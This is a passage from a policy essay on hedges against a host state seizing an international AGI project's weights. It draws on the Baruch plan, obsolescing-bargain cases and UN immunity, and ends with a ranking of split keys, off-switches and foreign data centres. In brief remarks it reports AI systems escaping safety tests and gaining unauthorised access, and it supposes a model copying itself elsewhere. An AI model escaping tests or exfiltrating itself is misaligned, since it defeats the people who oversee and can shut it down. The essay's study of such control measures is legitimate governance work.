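In 1946 the stakes were much higher, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gave up what it held. That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the UN with the American plan for controlling atomic energy. He had toughened the earlier Acheson-Lilienthal proposal by adding swift punishment for violators and removing the Security Council veto on atomic matters.

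*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says the plan contained a "hidden U.S. veto". The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States gave up little in the early stages, so the Americans could have collected the information and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, both unknown to the Americans, and that it would have to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

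A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic bombs, which only the United States had, within three months of a treaty coming into force. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks.

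Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have changed the result. Stalin had committed to building a bomb. Many American officials believed that Soviet industry was too backward to catch up and that their monopoly would therefore last for years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed more than the Soviet government would tolerate.

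Baruch spent much of his effort on abolishing the veto. Critics pointed out that this hardly mattered, because other countries could do whatever they thought necessary, including go to war, if one broke the treaty. Negotiators for an AI project could make the same mistake by arguing over the American 52% share and paying too little attention to where the chips are.

If the partners in MacAskill's plan first stopped their own frontier training and guaranteed the supply of chips, the United States could take those benefits and leave before it put any weights under shared keys. The partners could reduce this risk by tying the steps together, for example by releasing each batch of chips for American sites only when a data centre of similar size was running abroad.

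### The security reservation of 1947

The United States wanted the UN to have its headquarters in New York, and an office building posed little threat to it. Even so, when Congress authorised the headquarters agreement in August 1947, it said that nothing in the agreement would weaken the country's right "to safeguard its own security". The reservation also kept full US control over the entry of foreigners into any part of the country except the headquarters district, its immediate vicinity and the routes needed to reach it.

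The UN's lawyers have denied that this lets the United States keep out people invited to the UN, but American governments have kept some out anyway. They refused visas to Arafat in 1988 and to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, in 2025. Abbas addressed the General Assembly by video.

A Congress that wanted such a clause for diplomats would surely want one for the most capable AI in the world. The partners might concede a narrower version that gave the United States the final say on visas but no power over the project's machines, weights or keys. Even this version would let the United States keep out foreign engineers and inspectors.

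### Allies with a few data centres

An ally that hosted a small part of the project would give up much less. In the earlier example, each of eight partners had 6.25 units. A government that seized that many would need eight years to train the next model, so it would lose very little by promising not to seize them. The exception is a site with usable weights, where the government could run about 62,500 copies of the current model.

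The ally would also get protection in return. Its main fear is probably that the United States will shut it out, and shared keys and foreign data centres would make that harder.

A key share would attract spies and American pressure, and some governments might prefer not to hold one so that nobody could demand it from them.

Allies would also want to keep some emergency powers of their own. The Dutch government would have to promise not to treat the project as it treated Nexperia in 2025. It might agree if everyone else made the same promise, but it would have trouble persuading its parliament to accept stricter terms than the United States had accepted. An American security exception would therefore probably spread to the other agreements.

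### A small neutral host

Switzerland and Luxembourg would probably be the easiest to persuade. Geneva is home to about 40 international organisations, and if the Swiss government raided one of them, the others would wonder whether to stay. Switzerland has already signed strong protections for the Bank for International Settlements, and Luxembourg has done the same for Estonia's servers.

Whether a small host could keep its promise under pressure from a large state is less certain. In February 2009 American prosecutors were threatening to indict UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, for helping Americans evade tax. The Swiss regulator ordered UBS to hand over data on around 300 customers before Swiss courts had decided their appeals, although bank secrecy was one of the best-known promises in Swiss law. That August the government agreed to process American requests for data on about 4,450 accounts.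 A Swiss court blocked part of the deal in January 2010, but parliament allowed it to go ahead by approving it as a treaty.

The United States got this from a wealthy country with independent courts, in a dispute about unpaid tax. It would presumably press much harder over AGI. A small host might also ask why it should take the risk. A data centre uses a lot of electricity and employs few people, and this one could make the country a target for foreign spies or even missiles.

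### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

A host state may sign generous terms and later want different ones. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern, now called the obsolescing bargain, in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls it the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments.

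A mining company that has not yet invested can go elsewhere, so the government offers low taxes and few restrictions. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it, so the government can raise taxes, demand a share of the profits or take over the mine.

In 1967 Chile bought 51% of El Teniente, a huge copper mine, from the American company Kennecott, which stayed as a partner on better tax terms. In 1971 Chile's congress voted unanimously to nationalise the big copper mines. The government then deducted what it called past excess profits from the compensation, which left Kennecott with nothing for its remaining 49% of the mine.

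Kennecott had prepared for this by lending the money from the 1967 sale back to the mine, with a guarantee from the Chilean state that Kennecott could enforce in New York. When Chile stopped paying, Kennecott persuaded a court there to freeze Chilean accounts, and in 1972 Chile began paying that debt.

Sauvant and Wells (2021) argue in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* that governments can no longer easily renegotiate natural resource contracts, because investment treaties now protect investors. But as in the Yukos case, such treaties mostly provide compensation, which would not stop a host state from having AGI to itself.

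Data centres seem to fit Vernon's pattern well. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says governments now compete for AI data centres with tax incentives, permits and grid access. It warns investors that these governments could change their rules on tax, energy, data or national security once the money is spent and the building can't be moved.

An AI project's value could also rise much faster than a mine's. In the example at the start of this section, a seizure was worth 200 and a fully effective hedge cost the state 20. If the value of a seizure doubled every year, the hedge would cost more than 30 after about seven months, and the state would no longer sign. Penalties would also lose their effect. Sanctions by the partners that cost the host 250 would outweigh its gain from a seizure for only about four months.

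The hedges should therefore be in place early, before the project has a model that its host badly wants. Signing an agreement early isn't enough, because the host can reopen it later. Unlike a promise to supply electricity or admit foreign staff, a data centre already running in Canada or a key share held in Tokyo doesn't depend on the host's continued cooperation.

Some hedges also remain more effective than others as the project becomes more valuable. A fixed fine matters less as the model improves, whereas losing access to the model matters more. The partners could also require a new data centre abroad for every one built in the United States, so that the balance does not shift as the project grows.

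AI's need for new chips works against Vernon's pattern. Chile could run El Teniente for decades after Kennecott left, but if a host state can't make the chips itself, its partners regain some bargaining power each time a data centre needs new ones.

### An immune project that answers to no voters

A host's strongest objection is that it would give up control over something dangerous on its own territory. Its police could not enter, its courts could not hear complaints, and its voters could not remove the people in charge. Governments already worry about this kind of danger. In September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission said that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

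The UN's record in Haiti considerably strengthens the objection. In October 2010 sewage from a UN peacekeeping camp caused a cholera epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. The UN had agreed with Haiti to set up a claims commission for people harmed by its mission, but never did. In 2013 it rejected the victims' claims. Some victims sued in New York, where the courts held that the UN was immune. The UN apologised in December 2016 and announced a $400 million fund, but governments contributed only a small part of it.

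A project under national control may not answer to voters either. Most members of Congress who voted to fund the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did not know what they were funding. An international project would at least answer to several governments. But someone living near the data centre could reasonably reply that most of those governments were foreign, and that local residents would be the first to suffer from an accident there.

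The host could ask for three concessions, which would cost the partners very different amounts of protection.

The project could waive its immunity from lawsuits over harm it causes. In Haiti, the UN decided for itself whether to accept claims, so an AI treaty should give this decision to an independent panel and require the project to carry insurance. A waiver that covers only compensation would weaken the project's protection slightly. If the waiver also let a court demand documents, the host state could arrange a lawsuit and ask for the training code.

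The host would risk more by granting inspection rights, because inspectors who can judge whether a training run is dangerous have to learn how it works. Some of them may report to an intelligence service. In the 1990s, the United States used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The project could draw its inspectors from several countries, require them to use its computers, and have them test the model without seeing its weights. The host might still learn enough about the training methods to retrain the model sooner after a seizure.

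Letting the host state enter in an emergency would be the most damaging concession, since copying the weights might take less than a day. Governments also tend to hold on to emergency powers. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades.

A host state that fears an accident mainly needs to stop the machines, and it can usually do that already by cutting off the electricity. The treaty could let the host cut the power for up to three days without entering the building. Inspectors from other countries would then decide whether the machines could restart. This would barely weaken the protection of the weights. The host could still use the threat of shutdowns for extortion, since the project would lose 30 days of work if the host stopped it ten times a year. The treaty could therefore limit the host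 to two stops a year unless the inspectors agreed to more.

Cutting the power would not help if a model had already copied itself to computers elsewhere. The host would then need records and advice from the project's staff, and the treaty could require the staff to provide both immediately.

### What governments have said and done

American officials rejected international control of AI in 2026. On 22 September President Trump called it a "globalist scheme" (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026)). Four days later, after talks with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he said he would "rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot" (Reuters, *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026)). He was talking about China, so the remark doesn't settle whether he would share a project with allies. But the United States is also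 far ahead of its allies, so his reason would apply to them too. American officials reasoned in much the same way about the atomic bomb in 1946.

Trump accepts some voluntary arrangements at home. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he announced an accord on AI concerns with the leaders of six large American technology companies. China was more open to international oversight, provided it took place within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

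The 21 countries in the September statement went further and asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance, and bring states together when AI passed agreed capability levels. Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, all founders in MacAskill's plan, signed the statement. The United States, Britain and Japan did not, though Stanciuc notes that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker his own global agreement. A body that supervises other people's models would also require much less of its members than a shared project would.

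Governments have launched one joint project, which is small and European. On 2 December 2026, seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission announced the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will start with more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as Schwarz Digits and the American chip designer AMD. It is due to begin work in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

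The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, or roughly 1% of the number in Amazon's project for Anthropic. The European laboratory will be based on open science, so a host would gain little by seizing its results because it could already read them. The project shows that European governments can agree to pool money and chips when none of them has a lead to protect, but not whether they would accept limits on a frontier project that one of them hosted.

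### A ranking by likely acceptance

The order below is for the leading state, whose consent would be hardest to get. It is a judgement based on the cases above, and the other two columns often differ from it.

| Hedge | Leading state | Ally hosting a small part | Small neutral host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Host agreement with a security exception | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| 2. A minority of the data centres abroad | Likely | Likely | Likely, if it has enough electricity |
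| 3. Encrypted backup abroad | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| 4. Split keys | Possible, if nobody can decrypt without it | Likely, with some reluctance to hold a share | Possible |
| 5. Enough compute abroad to match what it could seize | Unlikely | Likely | Possible, but few have the electricity |
| 6. Host agreement without a security exception | Very unlikely | Possible, if others sign the same terms | Likely |
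| 7. Foreign off-switches on its own territory | Very unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| 8. Moving an existing project to another country | Very unlikely | Likely to welcome the project | Possible, but afraid of retaliation |

Host states would most readily accept a host agreement with a security exception, because governments sign such agreements routinely and lose little by them. The United States has also shown it will accept some data centres abroad. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run much of the capacity. The United States would be much less willing to have as much compute abroad as it has at home, which on the earlier numbers would leave none of the project's chips in the country.

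Split keys would be easier for the United States to accept than balanced compute because they would let it keep the buildings, the jobs and most of the engineers. They could also include an American veto, as in the scheme that encrypts the model's key twice. An encrypted backup is easier to accept than either, as long as the United States has a usable copy of its own.

Off-switches rank near the bottom because foreigners could use them to stop machines on American soil, perhaps during a war. The United States would be very unlikely to give eight foreign governments a power that it restricted even for its own suppliers in June 2026. But it might well support off-switches on the project's data centres in other countries, where its own officials would hold one of the keys.
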